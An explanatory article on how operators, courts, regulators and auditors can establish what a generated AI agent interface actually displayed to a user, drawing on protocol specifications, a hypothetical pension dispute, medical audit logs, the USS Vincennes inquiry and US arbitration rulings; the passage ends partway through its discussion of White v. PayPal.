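# Establishing what an AI agent showed its user: records, audit and liability

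## How an agent builds a screen, and why no copy remains

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts for its user by looking things up, calling other software, filling in forms and carrying out transactions. Early agents replied almost entirely in text. Many now reply with a screen, such as a comparison table, a booking form or a chart with a button under it. This kind of screen is called a generated interface: a model produces its content and layout on request for one user, instead of a designer laying out a page in advance for everybody.

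The firm or agency that runs the agent is its operator. The operator's servers usually keep a log, a dated list of the messages and events that passed through the software. The log has no picture of the screen, because the user's own phone or laptop does the rendering, the step that turns code or a description into visible pixels. Those pixels vanish when the user closes the panel, so no picture remains unless she took a screenshot. A dispute over what was on the screen may not start for years.

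The pension case is an invented example. In December 2026 a saver opens her pension provider's app and asks its agent whether to move her savings to another fund. The agent draws a panel that compares her present fund with a second one and includes a button to approve the transfer. Her present fund takes 4% of the savings of anyone who leaves. The panel shows this exit charge below the visible area, so she has to scroll to see it. She approves the transfer, and the charge on her $50,000 comes to $2,000. Two years later she sues, saying nobody told her about the charge. The provider replies that it was on the panel. The judge in 2028 does not know where on the panel it appeared.

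### What the model writes

The model receives the saver's question along with material she never sees: the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, and any account data the agent has fetched. The model's output then depends on which of two designs the operator has chosen.

In the free-form design, the model writes a whole web page. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Google. It gives a Gemini model long instructions (the goal, planning guidelines, examples, technical rules) and access to tools such as search and image generation. The model returns one page and its images. Small programs called post-processors then repair common faults, and the user's browser renders the result without further changes. Generation often takes a minute or two. Streaming the page cuts the wait by about half, but users then start working with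 an incomplete page.

The user's page can already differ from the model's output at this stage. The post-processors work on the page after the model has finished with it. Tool results can also go straight to the browser without passing through the model, which is more efficient. If the pension provider's fee database feeds the panel that way, the model's output contains an instruction to fetch a number, but not the figure "4%" itself.

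On prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chat answer 82.8% of the time. When it was compared with pages that hired web developers had built for the same prompts, they preferred the generated page in 35.3% of comparisons and the developers' page in 50%. The improvement is recent, since 60% of outputs from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite contained errors and none from Gemini 3 did. Leviathan and colleagues left waiting time out of the comparison. They also measured preference and not whether raters noticed any particular line on the page, which is the question the pension case depends on.

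In the second design, the model sends a description of the screen instead of code. Google's *Introducing A2UI* gives the security risk of running model-written code on a user's device as the reason. Under A2UI, an open protocol, the app holds a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only those. The agent sends its request in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and the app draws the screen with its own components. The A2UI (2025) specification includes a basic catalogue of 18 components, which most production apps will replace with their own.

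Layout and data travel separately. In a much shortened form, the pension panel might look like this:

```
{"id": "root", "component": "Column",
 "children": ["comparison", "approve", "exit_charge"]}
{"id": "exit_charge", "component": "Text",
 "text": {"@path": "/presentFund/exitCharge"}}
```

The first entry stacks three items, with the button above the exit charge. The second reserves a line of text for the charge and points to the place in a separate data store where the app will find the value, which a later message fills in. Here too the model need not handle the figure. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) presents it as a benefit that A2UI can attach data on the server, so that sensitive values never reach the model. The two entries don't fix where the visible area ends, so the charge may be in plain view on a large monitor but two swipes down on a phone. Some components in the basic catalogue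 hide content on any device, such as a scrollable list, a set of tabs, and a dialog that opens only when the user presses a button.

A third pattern lies between the two. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that connects AI assistants to outside tools, and its *MCP Apps Overview* describes how a tool can supply its own screen. A developer writes the page in advance as a template, which the assistant's app can inspect before anyone uses it. The data arrives when the model calls the tool, and can include text for the model and a richer set of values for the page. A transcript of what the model received may therefore contain much less than the user's screen showed.

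Some systems also produce screens that nobody sees. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts a structured plan of the interface, then writes code for several candidates. It scores each candidate out of 100 and rewrites the best one, until a candidate reaches 90 or five rounds have passed. If the pension provider's system worked like this and logged everything, its files might contain a draft with the exit charge in bold at the top. That draft would not prove what the saver saw unless the log also identified which version was displayed.

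Each design poses a different problem for proving later what the user saw. A free-form page is a file, and anyone who kept it with its images could reopen it, as long as the data it fetched live still exists. A component description is short and easy to search (an auditor could find every panel with an exit charge), but displaying it as the user saw it requires the app's own components from that date. With MCP Apps, the template is easy to keep, but the data that filled it is the part most likely to be lost.

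### From the server to the click

Once the page or description is ready, the agent has to send it to the app. AG-UI, an open protocol for this connection, turns each request into one ordered stream of events: text, tool calls, progress and state changes. Its draft specification recommends, but does not require, logging enough to audit what an agent did on a user's behalf. It does not cover how an interface should render anything, so a developer could follow it fully and have a complete record of the messages but none of what was displayed.

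On the saver's device, software called the renderer reads the messages and matches each abstract component to a real one. According to A2UI's project page, many different apps can render the same description, each in its own style. In MCP Apps, the page also adapts to its host app, which passes it a colour theme, language, time zone, available space and device type. The words can differ between users too. The A2UI specification lets a developer give a button a separate label for screen readers, which replaces the visible one, so a blind user may hear "Send Form" for a button marked "Submit".

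What appears on the screen also depends on timing, because the renderer starts drawing before all the data has arrived. The specification advises it to treat missing data as empty text or to show a loading sign. If a lookup fails, the renderer leaves the value blank or uses a preset one, and still draws the rest of the panel. The saver could in principle have pressed the button while the exit charge line was still empty. A description stored on the server would not reveal this, since it would contain the line and, a moment later, the value.

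Then she clicks. Whatever she typed or ticked on the panel has stayed on her device until now, because under A2UI input travels only with an action such as a button press. The message that goes back to the agent would look roughly like this:

```
{"version": "v1.0",
 "action": {"name": "approveTransfer",
            "surfaceId": "pension_panel_1",
            "sourceComponentId": "approve",
            "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:14:09Z",
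            "context": {"toFund": "B"}}}
```

The message sent when the user presses the button identifies the panel, the button, the fund and the time to the second, but not the exit charge. A developer can turn on an option that sends the panel's full data with every action, but it is off by default. The full data would include the charge, but not its position on the screen, the scroll position or the window size.

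An operator can collect more. The specification's example of a function that the agent may call on the device returns the screen resolution, and version 1.0 has optional slots for audit tags and signatures. But somebody has to decide to use them before the saver clicks. When the agent no longer needs the panel, it sends a `deleteSurface` message, and the renderer removes the panel and its data from the screen.

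### Where these screens appear in late 2026

Generated interfaces reached a mass public this autumn, when OpenAI launched Intelligent UI with GPT-6 on October 7, 2026. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT* (Levytam, 2026) reported that paying users would get the feature that day and free users the next. ChatGPT's answers can now include forms, charts and buttons, and users can have it build small tools on the spot. BriefTea's *GPT-6 Turns ChatGPT Answers Into Clickable Charts and Mini Apps* includes among its examples a retirement calculator, which is similar to the pension case.

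Google offers free-form generation in its Gemini app, where an experimental mode called dynamic view will "design and code a unique, single-purpose experience" for one prompt, according to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*. The AI Overviews in Google's search results can also build interactive tools, as *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reported in August.

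The component design has spread mainly through business software. A2UI reached its first stable version on November 11, and Motwani names Atlassian, Alation, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. In Jira, Atlassian's tool for tracking work, an agent that needs a decision adds an interactive card to the work item, and the team answers there. MCP Apps has been an official extension since January, and Model Context Protocol (2026) listed Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and Visual Studio Code as supporting it at launch or within days. One use it proposed was contract review, in which a user clicks to approve or flag highlighted clauses. A2UI screens can also run inside MCP Apps, and so inside Claude or Gemini. One company then runs the agent, another supplies the app that draws the screen, and either may hold the logs.

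### Why saving every version stops working

To prove what an ordinary web page contained, firms save each version with the dates it was live. When a customer complains about something she read on March 3, they look up the version for that date. This works because every visitor sees the same page. A provider that revises its page of charges once a month has 24 versions to keep after two years, and each one records what every customer who visited that month saw. Outsiders can keep copies too, since they see the same page as customers.

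When an agent generates the interface, the date no longer establishes what was on the screen. Suppose the pension provider has 200,000 savers and each asks for five panels a year. After two years the agent has drawn two million panels, and a saved copy of one is not evidence of what another contained. The provider can still keep dated versions of the model, the instructions, the component catalogue and the app. These narrow down what the agent could have shown the saver, but they don't settle it, because the model composed the panel afresh from her question and her data. A journalist or an opposing lawyer can't recover her panel by asking the agent the same question, because the agent will generate a new one.

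Even the same user cannot count on getting the same layout twice. In *Maru*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe someone who finds a generated table of apartments useful but can't be sure the next screen will keep its rows and columns. They built a system that carries such preferences forward and tested it with 12 people. Users' approval of the screens fell from 74% to 61% over a session with the system, and from 71% to 33% without it. The sample is small and the study concerns convenience, but it is also relevant to evidence, because a panel the saver requests on Tuesday is poor proof of what the panel she approved on Monday looked like.

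Ordinary engineering practices discard some of the evidence that might have shown what a user saw. AG-UI's *Serialization* describes how to store an event stream so that a user can reload a conversation and continue it. To save space, it recommends compaction, which merges a run of small changes into one final state and discards the steps in between. This loses nothing for someone resuming a chat. But if the pension panel first appeared without the exit charge and gained it four seconds later, the compacted record contains only the panel with the charge, and the saver may have clicked during those four seconds. Software updates also make old records harder to display, because a screen description written before a breaking change needs a renderer from before that change. According to the developer CopilotKit, as reported by InfoQ (2026), version 0.9 of A2UI changed the protocol's philosophy,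 JSON structure and schema together. Version 1.0 made further breaking changes to the catalogues.

Developers can avoid some of this loss. Mantis, an application for exploring maps of data, stores the full description of each generated view in the text of the chat and treats that text as the source of truth for audit. Mantis' *Composer generative UI* also includes a rule that replay must not reinterpret old content under the current settings. But Mantis keeps larger panels, which open beside the chat, in a limited store in the device's memory and leaves them out of the saved layout. So even a careful design can preserve what the model described and lose how the user's workspace was arranged when she read it.

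### Who asks later, and what they need

The judge in the pension case has to decide what was on this saver's screen at 10:14 on the day she clicked, and the evidence has to withstand challenge from the other side. A typical panel, or a demonstration of how the agent behaves today, helps only if someone can link it to the panel she was shown.

Regulators mostly care about patterns across many users. A financial supervisor would want to know how often the exit charge ended up out of view, whether this happened more often on phones than on laptops, and whether the frequency changed when the provider switched models. To answer those questions, a sound sample of a few thousand panels, which must include panels nobody complained about, is more useful than a perfect copy of one.

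An internal auditor works for the operator and checks its conduct against its own rules, ideally before a lawsuit. If the provider's policy requires every charge to appear above the approve button, the auditor needs the order of the components in each panel and the versions of the model, instructions and catalogue that produced the panel. The pixels matter less, because a component description will often be enough to show a breach, though it cannot show that a compliant panel also looked right on a small phone.

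Accident investigators have the need that is hardest to meet, because they must know the sequence of what the screen showed. The Model Context Protocol's announcement describes a typical use as a live display of server health, whose figures change as the system does. If an engineer shuts down the wrong machine while working from such a display, the investigator has to know which figures were on it in the seconds before, which had gone stale or blank, and what the agent was changing at the time. A single image from the moment of the command would miss most of that, and so would a log with compacted states.

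## What it means to say that a user "saw" something

Both sides in the pension case could be telling the truth. The provider's agent may have put the exit charge on the panel, and the saver may never have looked at it. The word "saw" doesn't distinguish between the two, because people use it for at least six separate claims. The table lists them for one line of text, "Exit charge: 4%".

| Claim | Evidence that would prove it | How it can be true and the next claim false |
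|---|---|---|
| Generated: the system produced the line | The model's output and the fee data, with times | The agent wrote the line in a draft and discarded the draft |
| Sent: the line left the server for her phone | The server's log of messages in her session | Her connection dropped, or her old version of the app had no component for it |
| Rendered: her phone drew the line | A report from the app, or an image of the whole panel made on the phone | The line lay below the visible area and she never scrolled |
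| Visible: the line was within the visible area | The line's position, the scroll position and the window size, or a video of the screen | She was looking at the button |
| Noticed: she took the line in | Eye tracking, her own words, or an action that makes sense only if she had read it | She took 4% for a yearly fee that she was already paying |
| Understood: she knew that leaving would cost her $2,000 | A message or an answer in which she gives the amount or explains the charge | |

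Each of these claims must also have been true before the user acted. The saver clicked at 10:14:09, so evidence that a charge scrolled into view at 10:14:12 does not help the provider.

If the panel was her only source of information, the saver only has to show that one step in this sequence failed. For example, if the server log has no trace of the charge, she can't have noticed it. The provider has to prove every step, because the server could have sent the line without her having it in view, noticing it or understanding it. But she may have had other sources. If she wrote to a friend a week earlier that leaving the fund would cost her 4%, that message is good evidence that she understood the charge, even if nobody can reconstruct the screen.

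### Which claim the law asks about

Courts often don't need to know whether a user actually noticed a term. In web-contract disputes, US judges study the design of the page to decide whether there was inquiry notice, meaning that a reasonable user would have noticed the term. The provider therefore needs detailed evidence of the screen, including the size and colour of the exit charge, its distance from the button, and whether it was visible without scrolling. A charge in large type right above the button would probably count against the saver even if she wasn't paying attention when she clicked.

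In Intel v. Sulyma (2020), the US Supreme Court considered when a person has "actual knowledge" of information disclosed to him. A former Intel employee had sued over how his retirement money was invested. The time limit for his claim was shorter if he had actual knowledge of the facts, and Intel argued that he did because he had visited the plan's website many times and it disclosed them. He testified that he did not remember reading the disclosures. The Court held unanimously that a person has actual knowledge only of what he is in fact aware of, so disclosure alone was not enough. It added that an employer can still prove awareness indirectly, for instance with electronic records that the employee viewed the disclosures or evidence that he acted on them.

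Informed consent depends on both the disclosure and the person's ability to understand it. A surgeon who gives an English form listing every risk to a patient who reads only Portuguese has not obtained informed consent. Similarly, most savers could see "MVA 4.0%" (for "market value adjustment") on the pension panel and not understand it.

Criminal law can require the strongest proof of what a user saw. Suppose an employee approves a payment on a generated panel and the recipient turns out to be under sanctions. If the offence requires knowledge, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employee knew who the recipient was. A log entry showing that the name was on the panel helps, but a jury could still believe that she approved forty payments that morning without reading the names. Many legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so evidence that she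 closed a warning unread could hurt her defence more than evidence that she never received one.

Whether a record is sufficient therefore depends on the case. An image of the panel with the charge in clear view may settle a dispute over inquiry notice but still leave a prosecutor with most of the case to prove.

### What advertisers count as viewable

The advertising industry has had to define numerically when an ad counts as visible, because advertisers don't want to pay for ads at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down to. The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US non-profit that audits audience measurement, sets the standard. Cynopsis' *MRC Finalizes Mobile Viewability Guidelines* reports that a mobile ad impression counts as viewable when at least 50% of the ad's pixels are in view for one continuous second, or two continuous seconds for a video. Timing starts only after the ad has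 fully rendered.

The *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025), from the Council and a trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), treat viewability as the opportunity to see an ad, whether or not anybody saw it. Attention is the separate question of whether a person saw or heard the ad, and to what depth. Measuring attention requires filtering out automated traffic and including some indication that a user was present, because only a person can give an ad attention.

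Applied unchanged, the standard could count a panel as viewable even if the saver was never shown an important part of it. If the pension panel is 2,000 pixels tall and her phone shows only the top 1,200, the panel counts as viewable after one second because 60% of it has been in view, even though the exit charge, at pixel 1,800, has never been on the screen.

An operator could repair this by applying the test to each important line instead of the whole panel. The full-rendering rule would then help too, because the clock for the exit charge would start only once the figure had appeared. One second is still short, since adults read roughly four words a second. A user could just about take in "Exit charge: 4%" if she was looking there, but not a sentence explaining how the provider calculates it. The test also ignores legibility, so pale grey type on a white background passes as easily as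 black.

Advertisers can tolerate these gaps because they buy displays by the million, and errors in single cases matter little to them if the totals are sound. A regulator who wants to know how often savers had the charge in view could use a measure of this kind for the same reason. It is less suited to a judge, who has to decide whether one saver had the charge in view before one click.

### What medical records reveal about their readers

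Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, because malpractice suits often depend on what a doctor had in front of her when she made a decision. Electronic health records come with an audit log. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter et al., 2025) explains that the log tracks who used the system, when and from where, and what they did, including which parts of a patient's chart they viewed. US law requires such logs, but vendors differ in how much detail they store, and researchers have found inaccuracies in them.

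The logs have changed what a doctor can plausibly deny. When records were on paper, a doctor who testified "I never saw that result" often went unchallenged. Now the log has the exact time, and the doctor can only settle, according to the informatics professor Dean Sittig in *What if It's the EP's Word Against an EMR Timestamp?* (2017), an article for emergency physicians. This may be right as a prediction about juries, but it treats evidence that the doctor opened the result as evidence that the doctor noticed it.

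*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs to Identify Physician Actions* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) used logs to find out who opened each of 799 alerts and what the physician did next. A Massachusetts medical group had sent the alerts to 75 primary care physicians in 2010 and 2011, each about the medicines of an older patient who had just left hospital. The alerts went to the physician's inbox rather than popping up on screen, and a quarter of them were there with more than 157 other notifications. Most (593) only gave information, while 169 recommended a test and 37 recommended stopping a medicine or changing its dose.

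Somebody opened every alert, but in 172 cases it was a member of staff or another clinician rather than the physician it was addressed to. The team could trace what the physician did next for 616 of the 627 alerts that the intended physician opened. In 208 of these cases, about a third, the physician went straight to the patient's chart. In the other 408, the physician did something else or did nothing more in the system for five minutes, and the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

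In fifteen seconds a physician could read a short message and decide that it needs no action, or glance at it while talking to a nurse, and the log entry would be the same. Looking at a longer period helps only a little. By the end of the following day physicians had done something in the patient's record after 538 of the 799 alerts, but that figure includes looking at any part of the chart for any reason. In 154 cases they had viewed the list of medicines or ordered a medicine. The data are old and would not include a physician who phoned instead of using the record.

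These logs also contained no past snapshots of the screen, so Amroze and colleagues worked out how full an inbox had been when an alert arrived by collecting a year of earlier messages and subtracting those the physician had already dealt with. Many of the log's codes were undocumented. To decode them, a physician clicked through an invented patient's chart while a data manager checked which entries appeared, a test that an outsider with only the log file could not have run.

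The times in a log need the same caution. The article on timestamps gives an example from Kathleen Shostek, a risk manager. A hospital records a patient's heart trace at 23:57, and the doctor notes at 00:30 that it indicates a heart attack. The computer lists the trace as completed at 00:45, so the doctor appears to have read it 15 minutes before it existed. Clocks that disagree can produce errors like this. In the pension case, the phone records when the user clicked and the server records when the charge went out. If their clocks differ by a few seconds, the log could put the two events in the wrong order.

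Lawyers often receive the chart as a printout, and people who work with these printouts distrust them. Michael Moroney, a lawyer quoted in *Caution* (2016), an article for hospital risk managers, warned that a printout is unlikely to be an exact copy of what the nurse or doctor was working with. Kim Baldwin-Stried Reich, an expert witness on health records, said in Crowell & Moring's *Legal records lurking in EHRs add new wrinkle to malpractice lawsuits* that doctors find it hard to testify because the printout isn't what they saw when they made their decisions. Jodi Daniel, a lawyer and former federal health official, had heard of doctors who settled because they couldn't prove what information they'd had at the time. Her account is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted such cases.

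Printouts can mislead about what was recorded and when. In a case described in the risk managers' article, a patient left an emergency department against medical advice and was paralysed from the waist down a week later. He sued, saying he had followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor had typed into the record that he had warned the patient of paralysis, but the hospital's printout left the warning out. When the doctor made a new printout that included it, it looked as if he had added the warning after the lawsuit began. The audit trail and testimony from the software's vendor established that he had typed it before the patient left.

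A record can also contain a warning that the doctor never received. Jill Steinberg, a defence lawyer, described such a case in *EP Defendants Need Forensic IT Experts to Explain EMRs* (2017). A patient spent two weeks in intensive care after receiving a drug to which he was allergic. The chart listed the allergy, so the doctor appeared to have ignored it, but nurses had entered it after the reaction and the software had copied it into earlier entries. The patient dropped the suit after several months, once forensic experts had gone through the electronic record with his own expert.

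Steinberg suggests giving the other side supervised access to the live system. That would have solved the problem of the missing warning in the paralysis case, but it would not have been enough by itself in the allergy case, because the live system displays the chart as it is now, with the allergy included. Someone would still have to find out when each entry was added. Printouts also leave out the choices in a drop-down menu, so a lawyer can't tell which options a nurse passed over. A record of the pension panel that included only the saver's final choice would likewise omit the options the saver didn't choose.

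A clinician who misses a critical detail in a long chart may still be liable for negligence, although Tewfik and colleagues found no US statute or precedent on how much of the chart a clinician has to review. As with inquiry notice, the court asks what a competent person would have noticed.

### The USS Vincennes

In the hospital cases, a good log eventually settled the argument. The 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner is a harder case because investigators had excellent recordings and still could not explain what the warship's crew believed they had read.

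On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, two missiles hit the plane and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) presents the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

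The ship's computers had recorded radar data, the plane's identification signals and the operators' button presses on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory, which signed for them, copied them and found the data to be of excellent quality. According to the tapes, the plane climbed steadily from take-off and was at 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. Witnesses and radar readings from a second ship, USS Sides, also indicated that it was climbing.

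Several of the crew remembered a plane coming down at them:

| Crew member | What he recalled | What the ship's system held |
|---|---|---|
| Air controller, plane 15 nautical miles away | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Identification supervisor, about a minute before launch as he recalled it | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots | 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots |
| Radar tracker, plane 10 nautical miles away | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |

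The tracker said of his figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The ship's report that day gave the same altitude. The first public account also followed the crew's account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described a plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

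Fogarty was puzzled enough to call in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Their explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a man who is sure he is facing an attack may reject data that don't fit. The tactical information coordinator, who reported the descent most insistently, had a readout that would have shown a climb. Crowe noted that three others had supported him but might not have reached their view independently. When one man in a noisy room is shouting that the plane is descending, four matching memories may be little better evidence than one.

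Another explanation makes the crew look less irrational. The ship had first tracked the airliner under the number 4474, which then changed to 4131. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the captain, Will Rogers, asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct for that track, but the computer had by then given the number to a US Navy jet. Fogarty's timeline fits this. In the last minutes an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the system held an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That is almost exactly the speed the crew remembered and far above the airliner's. But the altitude was 11,900 feet, so this explanation doesn't account for the 7,800. The system did hold about that altitude for the airliner at one moment, as it fell after the missile hit it. Some of the crew may have remembered that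 altitude and placed it a few seconds too early.

The recordings were least informative about the officers most involved in the decision. For many operators, investigators could work out from the tapes which aircraft each man had selected, and so what his readout contained. They couldn't extract this data for the captain or two of his senior officers, including his chief adviser on air defence. The large screens that the captain was watching couldn't display altitude in real time, and he relied on spoken reports. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, blamed the adviser for passing on a report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout in front of him. But a readout gave altitude only for an aircraft that the operator had selected, and nobody could establish what the adviser had selected. He testified that he had reacted to people he trusted, not to data.

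So there was strong evidence of what the system generated, patchy evidence of what each man's console displayed, and almost none of what anyone noticed. The reviewers also disagreed on whether the error mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, since the plane was approaching, had not answered warnings and had come from an airfield that fighters used. They agreed that the displays could be better. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the devices that displayed critical information on approaching targets.

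The saver in the pension case will testify about a panel she looked at once, two years earlier, with $2,000 at stake. The Vincennes crew gave their accounts within weeks of the event and were still wrong by thousands of feet. The saver's memory of the layout is unreliable even if she is sincere, and so is the memory of a provider's employee who recalls how the panels "always" looked.

### Evidence of attention

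A provider's lawyer might conclude that, since nobody can prove attention, the legal test should be only what was on the screen. There are good reasons for this view. The operator controls the display and can keep a record of it, but doesn't control where the user looks. A duty to prove that each user had read each line would push firms towards filming their customers' eyes. Inquiry notice already requires no evidence about the individual user.

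People leave some informative traces of attention. In their guidelines, IAB and MRC list time in view, scroll depth, clicks and pauses among the signals available from ordinary devices. They accept that no single signal may measure attention directly, and recommend combining the signals into a probability of attention. Researchers can also track the eyes of a group of volunteers, then train a model to predict from the device signals alone where other people probably looked. This could work well for a regulator studying thousands of pension panels, provided that someone has tested the model on similar screens. IAB and MRC caution that different methods may lead to different conclusions.

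In a single case, the signals are better at ruling out attention than at proving it. If the saver pressed the button 1.2 seconds after a panel of 150 words appeared, she hadn't read it. If her scroll position never changed, the charge at the bottom was never in view. Both conclusions are strong, and session-replay tools already collect the kind of data they require. A long dwell time is much weaker evidence that a user read a panel, because the panel can stay open while the user is away from the screen.

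Dwell time is even weaker evidence when the user is running an agent. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent's task may run for hours while its user looks at it for a few seconds at a time. Its prototype, Orvlet, shrinks each running task to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades to half-transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. This is sensible for a user who is trying to write, but because the label is designed to be ignored, it can stay on screen all afternoon and pass any test based on visible pixels and seconds without the user reading it. Orvlet leaves questions on screen until the user reads or dismisses them, but a log would still have to record which she did.

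Scrolling can sometimes support a finding that a user saw something. Suppose the saver scrolled down to the exit charge, stopped there for eight seconds, scrolled back up and then approved the transfer. Few judges would think it likely that she was distracted for exactly those eight seconds. Eye tracking would be more direct evidence, but hardly any operator will have it for an ordinary customer, and it records only where someone looked. A recording of the Vincennes crew's gaze could have shown Fogarty who looked at which readout, but not why a man with a climbing altitude in front of him called out a falling one.

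The best evidence of attention is usually something the person did next. In the alert study, physicians viewed or ordered medicines by the end of the next day after 49% of the alerts that recommended a change of medicine, compared with 16% of those that only gave information. This suggests that many of them had read the recommendation, although any one of them might have done so anyway. A specific response is more convincing. If the saver had asked the agent, before she clicked, whether the 4% came off her whole balance or only this year's contributions, her question would prove that she had noticed the charge, and the agent's answer would be strong evidence that she understood it.

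## How courts prove what a past web page looked like

Before a court can decide whether a user noticed a line on a web page, someone has to prove that the line was on her screen. Much of American judges' experience with this question comes from disputes over arbitration clauses. A customer sues a website, often on behalf of thousands of others, and the company replies that she accepted its terms of service, which send disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. Often she never ticked a box, and the page only had a notice near a button, such as "by signing up, you accept our terms". Lawyers call this a sign-in wrap. It binds her only if it put her on inquiry notice, so the company has to show the judge the page and prove that it is more likely than not the version she saw.

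### Snow v. Eventbrite: pages from the wrong dates

Sherri Snow, Linda Conner and Anthony Piceno sued the ticket seller Eventbrite in June 2020, saying it had withheld refunds for events cancelled or postponed because of the pandemic. Eventbrite asked the court to send them to arbitration. In *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (Orrick, 2020), Judge William Orrick refused that October because the company had not shown which pages the three had used.

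Eventbrite had six notices in use at any one time, because its desktop site, mobile site and app each had one for opening an account and another for buying tickets. For most of them, it gave Judge Orrick two images, one from January 2016 and one from 2020. But the plaintiffs said they had opened their accounts from January 2018 onward and bought the disputed tickets from December 2019 onward. Eventbrite did not say when the new design had replaced the old one, or whether there had been others in between. Its witness swore that the look had changed only "slightly" and that the notice had always been close to the button. Orrick answered that courts had sometimes decided these cases on small differences in design.

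The main obstacle to binding Snow was the date of the page image. Orrick examined the 2016 image of the page where she had supposedly paid, which showed a notice with a blue link directly above the "Pay Now" button. He found that the notice would have bound her if she had seen it. But she opened her account two years after that image, and nobody had sworn that the page was still in use then.

Eventbrite's other evidence was worse. It first said that Conner had signed up in August 2019 on a page with a "Continue with Apple" button, then said that no sign-up page had that button before April 2020. Its images of the checkout page showed the notice just above "Place Order", as if buyers had to scroll past it. The plaintiffs objected that the button stayed fixed at the bottom of the screen while everything else scrolled, so a buyer could press it without reaching the notice. Orrick found that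 the current site appeared to work that way, but he thought buyers would probably still come across the notice. An image of the whole pension panel could similarly mislead a judge about whether the user had to scroll past the exit charge.

Eventbrite's engineers could no longer run versions of the app from before 2019, so they read the old code and interviewed colleagues. They concluded that the notice's wording had always been substantially the same. Judge Orrick gave this evidence little weight because it covered the notice's text but not its design.

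### Snow v. Eventbrite: the engineer's account

Eventbrite tried again in November 2020. Orrick expected Eventbrite to provide a sworn statement that the page it had already shown him was in use on February 11, 2020, when Snow bought tickets to a music festival. Instead, Eventbrite said it had shown him the wrong page. It had moved most desktop buyers to a new checkout in September 2019, but the festival stayed on the old one because its organiser accepted payment through a service called Affirm.

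Eventbrite also corrected its image of Conner's page. It had made the earlier image with a newer version of the app than hers, on a phone in dark mode, which turns a white background black. Her version did not support dark mode, so she would have seen black and blue text on white. The correction helped Eventbrite, because Orrick had already found the notice on the black page too easy to miss, and he called the switch suspicious. In a footnote, he asked whether a notice must be clear enough in both modes if users may view the page in either. The plaintiffs had not argued this point, and he did not decide it.

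The judge still granted the motion in *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (Orrick, 2021). For each plaintiff, he set aside the disputed new images and relied on a checkout page that Eventbrite had also submitted the first time. In Snow's case, Eventbrite's director of engineering now swore that this page was in use for the event at the relevant time, and explained why. Eventbrite admitted that it did not know what the page had looked like for one of Snow's 14 orders, but the other 13 were enough.

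The plaintiffs also wanted the underlying files and metadata (stored details such as dates) for the terms of service. Orrick held that a sworn statement is enough unless someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. That is generous to Eventbrite, which had already sworn to the wrong pages. Orrick admonished the company and its lawyers at length. The plaintiffs questioned an Eventbrite executive under oath, but Orrick described some of the answers as vague and evasive. The plaintiffs had no record of their own to compare with the company's.

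Eventbrite had difficulty finding the right images, but Orrick wrote that requiring a picture of the page as the user would have seen it "is not burdensome", since a company need only save one whenever it changes the design. The law professor Eric Goldman had given similar advice on his blog after the first ruling, in *If You Want an Enforceable Online Contract*. He recommended that lawyers keep a dated log of every change, with a screenshot each time and a video if anything on the page moves. He conceded that this is harder than it sounds, because engineers can change a page without telling the lawyers.

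### White v. PayPal: what a still image leaves out

Five years later PayPal had the same trouble. It owns Honey, a browser extension that looks for discount codes, and users sued, saying Honey had favoured codes from its partner shops over better ones. PayPal wanted arbitration and relied for much of its evidence on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Eric Goldman went through the ruling of February 23, 2026 year by year in *If You Don't Keep Good Records*, also on his blog.

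| Year of sign-up | What PayPal offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A reference to an archived page, but no screenshot of it | Refused, because the judge had no page to assess |
| 2016–2018 | Usable screenshots | Refused, because the notice was tiny and pale and users might not know what "TOS" meant |
| 2019 | A screenshot of sign-up by email | Refused, because apparently none of the plaintiffs had signed up by email |
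| 2020 | A screenshot with a checkbox for accepting the terms | Refused, because nothing proved that users had to tick it |
| 2021–2022 | Screenshots with no notice on them | Refused, because the judge could not tell what users saw after choosing how to join |
| 2023–2024 | Screenshots with a legible notice above a button marked "Agree" | Granted |

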